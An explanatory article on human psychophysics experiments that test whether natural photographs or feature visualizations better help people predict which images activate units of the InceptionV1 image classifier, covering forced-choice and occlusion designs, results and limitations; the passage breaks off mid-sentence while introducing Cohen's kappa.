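# Can people predict what activates a neural network unit? Experiments with natural images and feature visualizations

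## Units, the images that activate them, and how prediction is tested

A neural network that classifies photographs computes its answer in many small steps. Engineers design the network's general layout, but training sets the millions of numbers that determine what each step does, so nobody can tell from the design what a given part of the finished network detects. Interpretability research tries to find out. One standard method is to collect the images that a part responds to most strongly and have a person infer from them what it detects. If the images are full of dogs' faces, for example, that suggests the part detects dogs' faces.

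The inference may be wrong, and the person who makes it may never notice, because almost any nine pictures have some theme in common. A better check is to have the person use the theme to predict something new, such as how the same part will respond to an image outside the set. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were to the best of their knowledge the first to measure how well people make such predictions about the intermediate parts of a network, as opposed to its final answer. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network, the usual type for images.)

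### Units and their activations

The network in that experiment is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which learned to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet. A convolutional layer moves small filters across the image, or across the output of the layer below. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, one for every position, called a channel or feature map. The number is high where the local patch matches the filter. InceptionV1 has nine blocks, each with hundreds of channels and four parallel branches that differ mainly in filter size. Channels in the lower layers tend to respond to stripes, colours and textures, while those in the higher layers respond more to objects or their parts.

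Ranking photographs by how strongly a channel responds to them requires one number for the whole grid. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, call a channel a unit and take the average over all its positions. For a grid of H rows and W columns, the activation of the unit on an image x is

a(x) = (1 / HW) · Σ A(i, j),

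where A(i, j) is the response at row i and column j and the sum runs over the whole grid.

The average doesn't show where in the image the response arose or how concentrated it was. In a grid of 100 positions, the activation is 1 whether ten positions respond with 10 and the rest with 0, or all of them respond with 1. A small, vivid detail can therefore produce the same activation as a faint texture spread over the whole picture. Activations can also be negative, because Borowski and colleagues read the values before the network sets negative numbers to zero. So it makes sense to look for the images that activate a unit least as well as those that activate it most.

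### Two ways of displaying a unit

The simpler display consists of natural exemplars, which are real photographs that activate the unit strongly. To find them, Borowski and colleagues ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images through the network and sorted them by the unit's activation. They took strongly activating photographs from the top of the list and weakly activating ones from the bottom. This procedure has almost nothing to tune, but it can only find images that are already in the dataset.

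Feature visualization instead synthesises an image to activate the unit. The method dates from 2009, and the experiments test the version in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill. Because the network's output at any layer is generally differentiable with respect to the pixels, a computer can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the unit's activation, and by how much. The optimiser starts from random noise, shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. This is gradient ascent, the reverse of the procedure that trains networks, and it changes the image while the network stays fixed.

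Done naively, it fails. The result is an image full of fine-grained noise to which the unit responds strongly and in which a person sees nothing. Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples, images with small alterations that make a network err. Some constraint has to steer the optimiser towards images that people can read, and the usual way to write the problem is to maximise, over all images x,

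a(x) − λ R(x).

R(x) is a regularisation penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a natural one, and λ sets how much the penalty counts against the activation. A typical choice for R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large in a noisy image. This penalty also discourages legitimate edges.

Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* were optimised without any explicit penalty. Each image took 2,560 steps, and before each step the optimiser shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. This favours shapes that still activate the unit after small movements over noise patterns that work only when perfectly aligned with the network's filters. The optimiser also adjusts spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours rather than single pixels, which further reduces fine-grained noise. Olah and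 colleagues are not certain whether this change of coordinates only speeds up the search or also changes which image it arrives at.

They place all these choices on one scale. At one end there is no constraint, and the result is noise. At the other end the constraint is so strong that only actual photographs qualify, so the search returns natural exemplars. The methods in between are penalties on high frequencies, random transformations, and learned models of what photographs look like. Moving towards the photographic end makes the images more realistic but, in their assessment, raises the risk of misleading correlations.

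One synthesised image can also give too narrow a picture of a unit. For one unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1, plain optimisation produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once and added a diversity term, which rewards the images for differing from one another. To compute it, they take for each image the matrix G whose entry G(i, j) multiplies the responses of channels i and j at each position and sums over positions. This matrix records which channels are active together and ignores where, so it captures something like the style or texture of the image. The diversity term is

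D = − Σ cos(G, G′),

summed over all pairs of images in the set, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two matrices, equal to 1 when one is a multiple of the other. The optimiser maximises D together with the activation.

With the diversity term, some of the images for the dog-head unit had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly fit this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. However, the term can also introduce unrelated objects or make the images differ in unnatural ways. In some cases it revealed that a unit had no single theme. One unit, for example, responded to cats' faces, foxes' faces and car bodies. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and Olah and colleagues took them as a sign that single units may be the wrong thing to interpret.

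### The claim that optimised images isolate causes

Olah and colleagues argue for optimising images even when photographs are available, because optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". *Feature Visualization* illustrates this with units whose photographs and optimised images suggest different readings. The photographs that most activate one unit suggest baseballs, while its optimised image suggests stripes. For another unit, the two readings are animal faces and snouts.

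Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate the idea with dogs' eyes and faces, which nearly always occur together in photographs. A unit that responds to eyes could therefore have much the same natural exemplars as one that responds to whole faces, and nobody could tell the two units apart by looking at those images. An optimiser can draw an eye without a face because, in principle, it adds only what raises the activation, not features that merely tend to appear alongside the cause.

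If the claim is true, people who have seen the optimised images should know what causes the unit to activate. They should therefore be better than people who have seen only photographs at predicting which change to an image will lower the activation. Olah and colleagues did not test this with human participants, but compared the optimised images with dataset examples by eye.

People had doubts about feature visualizations before the experiments. Authors often hand-picked the units they published, so readers could not know whether the network's other units looked as clear. Regularisation makes the images legible, but it might also shape their content, so that part of what a person sees reflects the regularisation more than the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues add that knowing where a function has its maximum is not enough to describe it, so an image at the peak may reveal little about the inputs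 that activate the unit at, say, 70% of its maximum.

### How an experiment tests prediction

Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on physical stimuli, has long dealt with a similar difficulty. When people are asked whether they saw a very dim light, their answers depend partly on what they saw and partly on how readily they say yes. A cautious person may see something and still answer no every time. Experimenters avoid this problem with a two-alternative forced choice, in which the light appears at either the top or the bottom of a screen and the person must say which. Someone who sees nothing will be right half the time by chance, so a score reliably above 50% means that the person picked up some information about the light, even if they felt unsure throughout.

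The experiments also need a way to score an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluations of interpretability mostly rested on "you'll know it when you see it". One alternative they proposed is forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. The correct answer is the model's actual output even when the model is wrong, so if a network labels a photograph of a wolf as a husky, the person should answer "husky". They also described counterfactual simulation, in which the person must say how to change the input to get a different output. They list binary forced choice too, in which people pick the better of two explanations, but this measures preference and involves no prediction.

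Forward simulation can be too easy because, as Hase and Bansal (2020) point out in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, many explanations directly reveal the output. For example, LIME, a widely used method for explaining single decisions of a classifier, displays a predicted probability, so participants can read the answer instead of predicting it. The experiments on units avoid this by explaining the unit once and then testing participants on other images. In the design of Borowski and colleagues, participants see reference images for one unit at the sides of the screen, usually nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. In the centre are two new photographs, the query images, one from each extreme of the activation ranking. Participants must say which of them also activates the unit strongly. Occasionally, one of the query images is a copy of a reference image, which makes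 the answer obvious. The experimenters use these catch trials to check whether participants are still paying attention.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's classification, experiments of this kind are human-grounded, meaning that real people perform a simplified task. Lay people can take part, and the experiments are cheaper than application-grounded studies, in which, for instance, doctors use an explanation while making diagnoses. Human-grounded experiments measure something narrower, though. If a participant matches photographs to a unit perfectly, the display contains information about the unit, but that information may not help an engineer find a fault.

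### Reading the scores

Accuracy in a forced choice is awkward to read because the scale starts at 50%. A rough conversion helps. Suppose that in a fraction k of trials the participant knows the answer, and in the remaining 1 − k the participant flips a coin and is right half the time. The expected proportion of correct answers p is then

p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1.

In the first experiment, participants chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural exemplars and 82% with feature visualizations. If they guessed at random between the two options whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 84% and 64% of trials respectively. A score of 60% would mean they knew it in only 20%. The chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of options. In *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers* (Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues, 2023), people identified letters from nine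 possible answers, so a random guess would be right one time in nine.

The model is a simplification. It belongs to what psychologists call high-threshold theory, which *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, contrasts with signal detection theory. In signal detection theory, an observer has graded evidence on every trial and picks the more likely option, so trials don't divide into knowing and guessing. That is probably closer to what happens when someone compares two photographs with a set of references and finds one somewhat more similar.

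Careless errors also distort the conversion. The usual formula for accuracy, as in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*, includes a lapse rate for errors unrelated to the trial's difficulty. If participants made such errors in 3% of trials, a score of 92% would mean they knew the answer in about 89% of trials, not the 84% that the simple formula gives. k also cannot represent the effect of a misleading explanation, because a person whom the references lead to the wrong image will score below 50%, which makes k negative.

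An average k of 84% might mean that participants knew the answer for most images of every unit, or that they always knew it for 84% of the units and never for the rest. Some of the knowledge may also not come from the explanation. When Zimmermann and colleagues asked which of two covered versions of a photograph activates a unit more, people who saw no reference images still scored 60%, which corresponds to a k of 20% from the photographs alone. Anything an explanation contributes in that task is in addition to this 20%.

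## Predicting which of two images activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues included natural exemplars as a simple baseline for feature visualizations, and wrote afterwards that they were surprised when the photographs did better. How much we can conclude from this result depends on what the participants had to do and which images they saw.

### A single trial

The participant sits in a darkened room, 60 centimetres from a monitor, with their chin on a rest. Nine reference images that strongly activate the unit appear on the right side of the screen, and nine that weakly activate it appear on the left. The eighteen references are either all photographs or all feature visualizations. To make the weakly activating visualizations, the optimiser minimises the unit's activation. The two query images in the centre are always photographs, and the participant must pick the one that strongly activates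 the unit.

Below each query image are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which stand for not confident, somewhat confident and very confident. Participants click one of these numbers to record both their choice and their confidence. There is no time limit, but the computer measures how long they take. After each choice, a black frame marks the chosen image and a green frame marks the correct one.

One of the easy units contrasts food with cats. The reference images show food on the right of the screen and cats on the left, so a participant would find it easy to choose between a new photograph of a meal and one of a cat. Other units have reference images with nothing obvious in common, so the participant has to look for some resemblance in colour, texture or shape.

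People without a background in machine learning got instructions that avoided technical vocabulary. They were told that a computer program has "favorite images" and "non-favorite images", and asked to choose the image that would also be a favourite. Everyone first practised on units that did not appear in the main trials, so practice and feedback could teach them how to do the task without revealing anything about the units tested later.

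### How the images were chosen

Before ranking the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, Borowski and colleagues resized each to 256 by 256 pixels and cropped it to the central 224 by 224. They planned to use 200 images from each end of the ranking, enough for 20 sets of nine reference images and one query image.

The researchers divided the 200 photographs into ten bins of 20 by rank, from most to least extreme, shuffled each bin and gave every set one photograph from each bin. They did this so that trials would not differ in difficulty because some participants saw more extreme photographs than others. The query image always came from the most extreme bin, to make the signal as clear as possible.

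They report in a footnote that their code mistakenly put every tenth photograph into the same set instead of every twentieth. The sets therefore drew on 110 different photographs at each end of the ranking rather than 200. The query image still came from the 20 least activating photographs at the weak end, but it came from ranks 91 to 110 at the strong end.

The error probably did little harm. An image ranked 110th out of 50,000 is still in the top 0.25%, so the strongly activating query images were still extreme. The researchers also used photographs as query images in every condition and selected them the same way each time, so the error gave neither kind of reference image an obvious advantage. Its main effect is that the results rest on fewer different photographs than planned. This matters a little, because the researchers used many sets so that no conclusion would depend on a few particular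 images.

### Ten experts and 45 units

Experiment I had three conditions: natural exemplars, feature visualizations, and no reference images. The ten participants knew or had worked with convolutional networks, and most were familiar with feature visualization, but none knew the purpose of the experiment. The researchers drew 36 units at random, one from each of the four branches in each of the network's nine blocks. They added nine units, one per block, that they or Olah and colleagues had picked for looking interpretable.

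Each participant completed one main trial per unit in each of the three conditions, for a total of 135 trials per person and 450 answers per condition. The researchers used different query images for a unit in each condition so that participants couldn't rely on remembering the answer. Blocks of trials with photographs alternated with blocks with synthetic images, and the order varied between participants. Anything a person learned about a unit in one of these conditions should therefore have helped them about equally in the other.

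Without reference images, participants scored near chance. If photographs that activate a unit strongly had generally been more colourful or crowded than those that activate it weakly, participants could have picked the right one without any explanation. Since they could not, any accuracy above chance in the other two conditions came from the references.

Participants chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials with natural exemplars and 82 ± 4% with feature visualizations (± two standard errors of the mean). Over 45 trials, this is about four mistakes with natural exemplars and eight with feature visualizations. Participants were also more confident with natural exemplars and answered about 3.7 seconds faster, so their higher accuracy did not come from taking more time.

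Inattention explains little of the result. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second, which suggests that between one and two per cent of answers were careless. The researchers kept all the data.

At the end of Experiment I, participants repeated six trials from each condition, the three in which they had been most confident and the three in which they had been least confident. They mostly gave the same answers when they had references, and did so less often when they had none. Accuracy rose most in the condition without references. Many participants said they remembered the repeated trials, and the green frame had already shown them the right answer, so the rise probably reflects memory.

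Feature visualizations helped people score 82%, well above chance, though photographs helped more. Explanations of machine-learning models do not always help people. Borowski and colleagues list fourteen other experiments in which people worked with such explanations, none of them about the intermediate parts of a network. The explanations helped in five experiments, did not help in three, and had mixed or unclear results in the other six.

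### Fewer references and lay participants

Experiment I included only experts and always showed eighteen references, so it left unclear how non-experts would perform and how much each part of the display contributed. Experiment II had 23 participants, ten experts and 13 non-experts. It used 80 units drawn at random from every second block of the network, 60 of which had not appeared in Experiment I. The display had four versions: one strongly activating image, one strong and one weak image, nine strong images, and nine of each. Every participant saw all four versions with both kinds of reference, in 20 main trials per combination.

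The scores for the smallest and the fullest display, together with those of Experiment I, were as follows.

| Reference images | Natural exemplars | Feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, nine strong and nine weak | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Experiment II, one strong | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| Experiment II, nine strong and nine weak | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |

For a single synthetic image, the paper's abstract gives 65% and its main text 64%, a discrepancy too small to affect any conclusion.

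Participants scored higher with natural images than with feature visualizations in all four versions. Adding more reference images and weakly activating images tended to raise the scores, though not every increase was statistically significant. From the smallest display to the fullest, the score rose by 18 percentage points with natural images and by 8 with feature visualizations. If we assume that participants either knew the answer or guessed, the share of trials in which they knew it rose from 46% to 82% with natural images and from 28% to 44% with feature visualizations.

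Additional photographs plausibly help so much because they narrow down what the unit could be responding to. A single photograph of a dog on a lawn leaves open whether the unit responds to the dog, the grass or the colour green. A second photograph of a dog on a sofa rules out the grass, and a weakly activating photograph of an empty meadow would do the same. Because photographs differ in many incidental ways, each additional one makes the common element easier to identify. With synthetic images, the variety comes from the diversity term, which can also add objects unrelated to the unit. The experiment did not test this explanation.

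The score for photographs barely changed between the two experiments, but the score for feature visualizations fell by ten points even though the display was nominally the same. Lay participants can't explain the drop, since they did as well as the experts. The cause may be the different units, or that participants in Experiment II kept switching between four kinds of display. The ranking of the two methods looks more reliable than the size of the gap, which was ten points in one experiment and 19 in the other. An online replication by Zimmermann and colleagues produced the same ranking.

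### Experts and hand-picked units

Experts and lay people scored about the same. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, gave p = .44 for expertise. If expertise made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 44% of such experiments. The benefit from photographs also did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .53). The kind of reference image clearly affected scores in both groups (p < .001).

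The groups had only ten and 13 people, so a small advantage for experts could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also divided the experts by how well they knew feature visualization. Those with more experience did worse with synthetic images in Experiment I but better in Experiment II, and some subgroups had only one person. Being a computational neuroscientist didn't help either. The researchers had thought it might, because neuroscientists also study images that maximally excite cells, in monkeys and rodents.

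The finding is useful mainly for people who design such experiments, who can recruit larger numbers of lay participants instead of relying on a few specialists. It doesn't show that expertise is worthless for interpreting networks, because the task relied on comparing photographs by eye, which everybody practises, and didn't let experts use their other knowledge, such as what units in a given layer usually detect. The researchers suggest telling future participants where in the network a unit is.

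Comparing hand-picked units with random ones helps check whether published feature visualizations show only the clearest cases. In Experiment I, participants did not score significantly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, either with photographs (p = .59) or with synthetic images (p = .18). When the researchers pooled both kinds of reference, they found a small difference (p = .035). They conclude that hand-picking units matters little.

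That conclusion is about prediction scores and is based on nine hand-picked units, all from the same branch of the network. The published images could still be prettier than average, because people may predict nearly as well with ugly ones.

### Easy units and hard units

For the easiest units, all ten participants of Experiment I answered correctly with both kinds of reference. These units seem to respond to clear object parts, such as those that distinguish dogs from humans, or to clear shapes, such as round rather than angular ones. Units with slightly lower scores often had a recognisable colour or texture.

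Two units were at the other end, with only four of the ten participants choosing the right image, which is no better than guessing. One was hard with synthetic references and the other with photographs, but nine out of ten participants were right about each unit when they saw the other kind of reference. The researchers attributed the difficulty to the variety of the images, in which they could not find a common theme.

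With only ten answers per unit, though, some units will score badly by chance. If all 45 units were equally easy and participants had an 82% chance of being right with synthetic images, at least one unit would still get four or fewer correct answers in about 15% of such experiments. With photographs and a 92% chance, this would happen in only about one in 500 experiments. So the unit that scored badly with photographs is probably hard to predict, while the one that scored badly with synthetic images may have done so by chance.

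The researchers looked for other sources of difficulty and found that the decisive feature was sometimes tiny, such as an eye. For one unit, the strongly activating image was a photograph of a frog. The strong references had earthy colours and the weak ones contained eyes. A frog has both, so the two sets of references suggested opposite answers. Most participants still chose correctly, eight of ten with synthetic references and nine with photographs.

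A unit in the lowest block responded to stripes in one direction rather than another. The direction was surprisingly clear in the photographs but looked random in the synthetic images. The researchers had expected synthetic images to work best in the lower layers, where units respond to simple patterns. They suspect that the diversity term and the standard settings, which they did not adjust for each layer, contributed to the problem. Photographs worked better than synthetic images in most layers, and only the lowest and highest blocks seemed slightly harder with either kind of reference.

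When the researchers looked through the trials, they were also often surprised that participants had identified the correct image, and they could not explain how participants had done it.

### How participants decided

In interviews after the experiment, participants mentioned colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations, small local structures and small objects. Most said that their strategy had changed over time.

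A few participants described a shortcut. If one of the two query images clearly resembled the weakly activating references, they chose the other, even when they couldn't see what it had in common with the strongly activating references. Someone can answer correctly this way without knowing what the unit responds to. The researchers varied the display in Experiment II because of these comments. Natural exemplars were still ahead in the versions that showed only strongly activating references, where the shortcut isn't available, so the shortcut cannot explain their whole advantage.

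A few participants found the synthetic images exhausting to understand, and four said that their first gut feeling about them was more reliable than longer thought. Participants also rated, from −100 to +100, how intuitively a set of synthetic images explained a set of strongly activating photographs. They did this for three units, one each from a low, a middle and a high layer, all chosen because they looked interpretable. The ratings varied widely between people and averaged near the middle of the scale. After Experiment II, they had risen significantly for only one of the three units.

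So people could use feature visualizations to predict activations without finding them intuitive. Hase and Bansal had seen a similar mismatch with explanations of text and table classifiers in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, where people's ratings of how helpful an explanation was did not predict how well they performed with it. This is a good reason to measure performance, but a high score does not prove that people feel they understand.

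### Does predicting better mean explaining better?

Borowski and colleagues claim in their title that natural images *explain* activations better, but their experiments measure prediction. On their project page, they describe the task more simply, as choosing which image in the centre "is more similar to those at the right side". Someone can do that by judging overall resemblance, without any theory of what the unit detects.

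Suppose a participant sees the photographs for the unit that responds to dogs' eyes and concludes that it detects faces. If the query images show another dog and a lorry, the participant will pick the dog for the wrong reason, and a green frame will mark the choice as correct. The same would happen with the next dog. Only a query that shows one feature without the other, such as a face with the eyes covered, could reveal the mistake, and photographs from the very top or bottom of the ranking will rarely do that.

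The problem affects the comparison between the methods as well as the absolute scores. In the forced choice, participants can use features that merely accompany the cause. If a unit responds to fins and fins usually appear in blue water, a participant who looks for blue water will often be right. Photographs contain the water, but an optimised image may not. The task therefore favours displays that include the correlations that *Feature Visualization* argues mislead people about causes. The higher score for natural images, 92% against 82%, cannot refute the claim that optimised images isolate causes. Reviewers and audiences made similar comments, and Zimmermann and colleagues designed their follow-up on covered images in response.

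The result is still informative, because the condition without references shows that people needed the display to answer. This can't be assumed in tests of this kind. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for human participants can bypass the explanation, so a correct prediction may not come from it. Here the participants did use the references, but it is still unclear what information they took from them.

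Doshi-Velez and Kim count a related exercise, the intrusion test for topic models, among forward simulations. Topic models sort the words of a text collection into themes, and in the test a person has to tell a model's true output from a corrupted version. Someone who passes understands enough to notice what doesn't belong. The forced choice on units can establish about the same level of understanding. It shows that the reference images allow a person to sort the two extremes correctly, but not which property of the images the person relies on.

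A stricter test would separate the explanation from the images that suggested it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) first writes down an explanation of a neuron, then uses only that explanation and a new input to predict the neuron's activation. If the explanation is "faces" but the neuron responds to eyes, inputs that contain one without the other can expose the error. The 2020 participants never had to put their idea of a unit into words, so nobody can check whether that idea was right.

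The evidence favours using other photographs, rather than feature visualizations, to predict which photographs in a collection will strongly activate a unit. The forced-choice task provides little evidence about which display is better for naming the property that the unit responds to.

### Testing photographs with photographs

Natural exemplars may have an unfair advantage because the query images are also photographs. Both come from the extremes of the same ranking of the same 50,000 pictures, and they share the same kinds of subject, lighting and composition. Synthetic images have strange colours and no scene, so a participant must first work out what a photograph with the same property would look like. The synthetic images also activate the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs do.

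Borowski and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that explanations of networks are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs, so natural photographs are the right test. They add that supporters of feature visualization present its independence from natural images as a strength because it supposedly captures more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, that precision should have helped people with photographs too, and it did not.

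The reply works for the practical question. Networks like InceptionV1 exist to process photographs, so an explanation that people cannot apply to photographs isn't much use for predicting what the network will do. The second argument is weaker, because a display can be precise and still hard for people to apply. If a synthetic image showed exactly the texture a unit responds to, but participants failed to recognise that texture on a real animal, their score would be low even though the image was accurate. The experiment measures the image and the viewer's ability to use it together, so a low score could be due to either.

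Participants might also have simply recognised categories, for example by matching a photograph of a husky to nine reference photographs of huskies. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this in their follow-up, which used 18 of the same units with references and queries from ImageNet's training photographs. Few of the reference images had the same label as the query image. Simple category matching is therefore unlikely to fully explain the results there, and probably in the original experiment too, although broader resemblances, such as both images showing animals, would not show up in the labels.

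The reply is less convincing for images outside ImageNet. Someone worried that a network will fail on unfamiliar images wants to know how a unit responds to inputs that ImageNet lacks. Every query image in this experiment came from ImageNet, so the scores don't show which display would help people predict those responses.

### Limits that the researchers concede

The researchers chose each part of the design to get the best possible performance out of people, and they warn that the scores may not carry over to less favourable conditions. The most important of these choices was to take the query images from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. Most photographs fall between these extremes, and a person who can tell the extremes apart may still be unable to say which of two intermediate photographs activates the unit more.

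A unit can respond to different things at different strengths. One neuron described in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. With references from the very top, participants would see skiers, correctly choose another skier and never learn about the dogs, so a perfect score would accurately measure only one part of the neuron's behaviour. *Feature Visualization* describes the ability to look across the whole range of activations as a big advantage of dataset examples over optimised images, but Borowski and colleagues used photographs only from the two ends. They said they would study query images with more similar activations, and later work found that people quickly struggle when they have to understand more of the range.

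All the scores come from one network, InceptionV1, which researchers regard as unusually interpretable. Opinions differ on how far the results should generalise. Some researchers have found deeper networks more interpretable, while other work suggests that similar features form in many networks. The experiments also used only one method of making synthetic images, with the settings that Olah and colleagues had published. A different method, or settings adjusted to each layer, might have narrowed the gap.

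Forward simulation is only one way to measure how useful an explanation is. The researchers say that their scores don't measure whether feature visualizations help with other tasks, such as comparing two networks. They also did not try showing participants photographs and synthetic images together, although Olah and colleagues had suggested that the two might complement each other.

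## Predicting what covering part of an image does to a unit

Photographs from the two ends of a ranking rarely show a feature without the things that usually accompany it, so in their 2021 experiment Zimmermann and colleagues covered part of each photograph. The experiment tested a claim about causes from *Feature Visualization*, by Chris Olah and colleagues.

### The argument behind the experiment

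The experiment rests on three premises.

1. A person who understands what causes a unit to activate can predict how a change to the image will alter the activation.
2. Covering a patch of the image is a change of this kind.
3. Feature visualizations show people what causes a unit to activate, and they do so better than photographs, which also contain things that merely accompany the cause.

If all three are true, people who have seen feature visualizations should predict the effect of covering a patch better than people who have seen photographs, and much better than people who have seen neither. Zimmermann and colleagues take the first premise from Judea Pearl's book *Causality*. Knowing a causal relation between two variables includes knowing how a change in one affects the other.

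If people do no better with feature visualizations, at least one premise must be false. The researchers doubt the third. However, the scores could also be the same because covering a patch is a poor way to change an image, or because people who understand a unit still can't apply what they know to this task.

The task simplifies Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual simulation. To test hundreds of people, Zimmermann and colleagues prepared two changes to each photograph, and participants only had to choose between them.

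### Placing the squares

The researchers ran 599,552 ImageNet training photographs, about half of the training set, through InceptionV1 and ranked them by how strongly they activated each unit. For each unit, they used the top 20 photographs as query images and took the reference photographs from the next places in the ranking. Every trial therefore uses a query image that activates the unit extremely strongly.

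They then covered part of the query photograph with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. The photographs measure 224 by 224 pixels, so the square takes up 40% of each side and about 16% of the area. The researchers compared all possible positions of the square and kept two of them. If x_p is the photograph with the square at position p, and a is the unit's activation, the two positions are

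p_low = argmin a(x_p) and p_high = argmax a(x_p).

The square lowers the unit's activation the most at p_low and the least at p_high. The copy with the square at p_high is the correct answer, because it activates the unit more. These positions make the difference in activation between the two copies as large as possible for a square of this size. The two squares may overlap.

Participants see nine reference images on the left of the screen and the original photograph on the right, with the two covered copies below it. They record their choice and their confidence as in the first experiment. In the instructions, the researchers refer to images that a machine "favors" and explain the task with an invented example. In the example, the reference images show bird-like shapes, and the photograph shows a bird, a dog and some water. The researchers placed one square over the bird and the other over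 the dog by hand, so the correct choice is the copy in which the bird is still visible.

Real trials are often harder than this. The participant has to find what the reference images have in common, look for it in the photograph, and judge which square hides more of it.

### Five kinds of display

Each participant saw only one of five displays. One showed nine feature visualizations and another showed nine natural exemplars, as in the first experiment but without the weakly activating images. A third combined the five most strongly activating photographs with four feature visualizations. People who interpret networks commonly look at both together, and Borowski and colleagues had not tested the combination.

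In another display, the researchers blurred each reference photograph except for one square patch, the same size as the squares on the query images. They chose the patch that kept the unit's activation highest. Participants could still make out the general scene but no details outside the patch. This display gave participants a stronger hint than the others because it showed which part of each photograph mattered most for the unit's activation.

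The last group saw no references at all. Its score shows how far people get by looking at the covered photographs alone.

This experiment used 18 of the units from the first one, taking one from each of two branches in each of the network's nine blocks. One branch applies three-by-three filters, and the other, called POOL, begins with a pooling step. Every participant answered one main trial per unit, plus three catch trials meant to be obvious. The researchers prepared ten sets of query images, and five people in each group worked on each set.

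### Testing people online

The experiment ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website on which people do small tasks for pay, and 323 people there took part. The analysis includes 250 of them, 50 for each display, who passed five checks that the researchers had fixed in advance:

- They answered all four trials of a practice block correctly, within at most five attempts.
- They got at least two of the three catch trials right.
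- They did not choose the same side of the screen in every trial.
- They spent at least 20 seconds on the instructions.
- They finished the whole experiment in between 90 seconds and 15 minutes.

When a participant failed a check, the researchers offered the place to someone else. Participants received feedback during practice but not in the main trials, so they could not learn about a unit from their mistakes.

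Participants without references did not have to reach a perfect score in practice, because practice trials have no obvious right answer without references. Their minimum times were also shorter, and they spent about three and a half minutes on the experiment, while the other participants spent more than six and a half. They may therefore have been less practised at the task, in which case the experiment slightly overstates how much the references themselves contribute.

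Before relying on online participants, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the first experiment with them. They tested one unit from each of the nine blocks and recruited 260 people, 130 for each kind of reference, which they calculated was enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original one. Participants chose correctly in 84 ± 3% of trials with photographs and 65 ± 3% with feature visualizations. In the laboratory the scores had been 92% and 82%, so online participants did worse with both, and the advantage of photographs was about twice as large. That advantage is therefore unlikely to have come from ten unusual people or from the conditions in the laboratory.

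### Every display helped a little

With the covered photographs, the large gap disappeared. Participants chose correctly in 60 ± 3% of trials without references and 67 ± 4% with feature visualizations (68 ± 4% in the paper's abstract). Those who saw the other displays scored between 66% and 67%. Only the group without references differed significantly from the rest.

Over 18 trials, these scores amount to about 11 correct answers without references and 12 with them. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, feature visualizations raised the share of trials in which they knew it from 20% to about 34%.

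The experiment cannot show that the displays are equally good. The errors of ± 3 or 4 points are two standard errors, and they combine to about ± 5 for a difference between two groups. With measured scores of, say, 67% for feature visualizations and 66% for photographs, the data would be compatible with an advantage of about six points for feature visualizations or about four for photographs, but not with a large advantage for either. If feature visualizations isolated causes while photographs mixed them with correlates, one would expect a clear gap, and participants showed none.

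Lack of effort probably doesn't explain why people did badly. The two first authors answered all the trials in all five conditions themselves, and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants. They had designed the task and had good reason to concentrate. They also saw the same photographs several times, and had judged which object was the main one in each before they began, so their scores probably overestimate what an attentive person can do. Online participants took about four to nine seconds per trial, and took longer when they had references, which suggests that they used them.

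### How far a simple rule gets

Zimmermann and colleagues looked for rules that could match the score of the group without references while using no information about the unit. They tried four:

- choose the copy whose square is further from the centre, because photographers tend to put important things in the middle;
- choose the copy whose square hides less of the main object;
- choose the copy whose square hides the less varied pixels, for instance a patch of blue sky;
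- choose the copy whose square hides the part that people are less likely to look at, according to DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in a picture.

The rules about the main object and about varied pixels did best, at 63 ± 1% and 63%, four points below the score with feature visualizations.

The rule about the main object may be more accurate than 63%, which is the average of three researchers' individual scores. The three judged by eye which object was the main one. In 58 of the 180 photographs they found none or could not agree, and the analysis replaced those judgements with coin flips. With a majority vote among the three, the rule scored 70 ± 2%, above the online participants' average with any display. If coin flips got half of the 58 unclear photographs right, the rule was correct for about 80% of the rest.

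A majority vote cancels out individual mistakes, so comparing it directly with the average of single participants makes the rule look better than it should. Still, when a photograph has a clear main object, the part that a unit responds to most is usually on that object. Someone who knows nothing about the unit can therefore often answer correctly, and an explanation can help only in the remaining trials.

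### What participants agreed on

Two groups can have the same average score and make entirely different mistakes. To find out whether people with different displays decided in similar ways, Zimmermann and colleagues compared their answers trial by trial with a statistic called Cohen's kappa,

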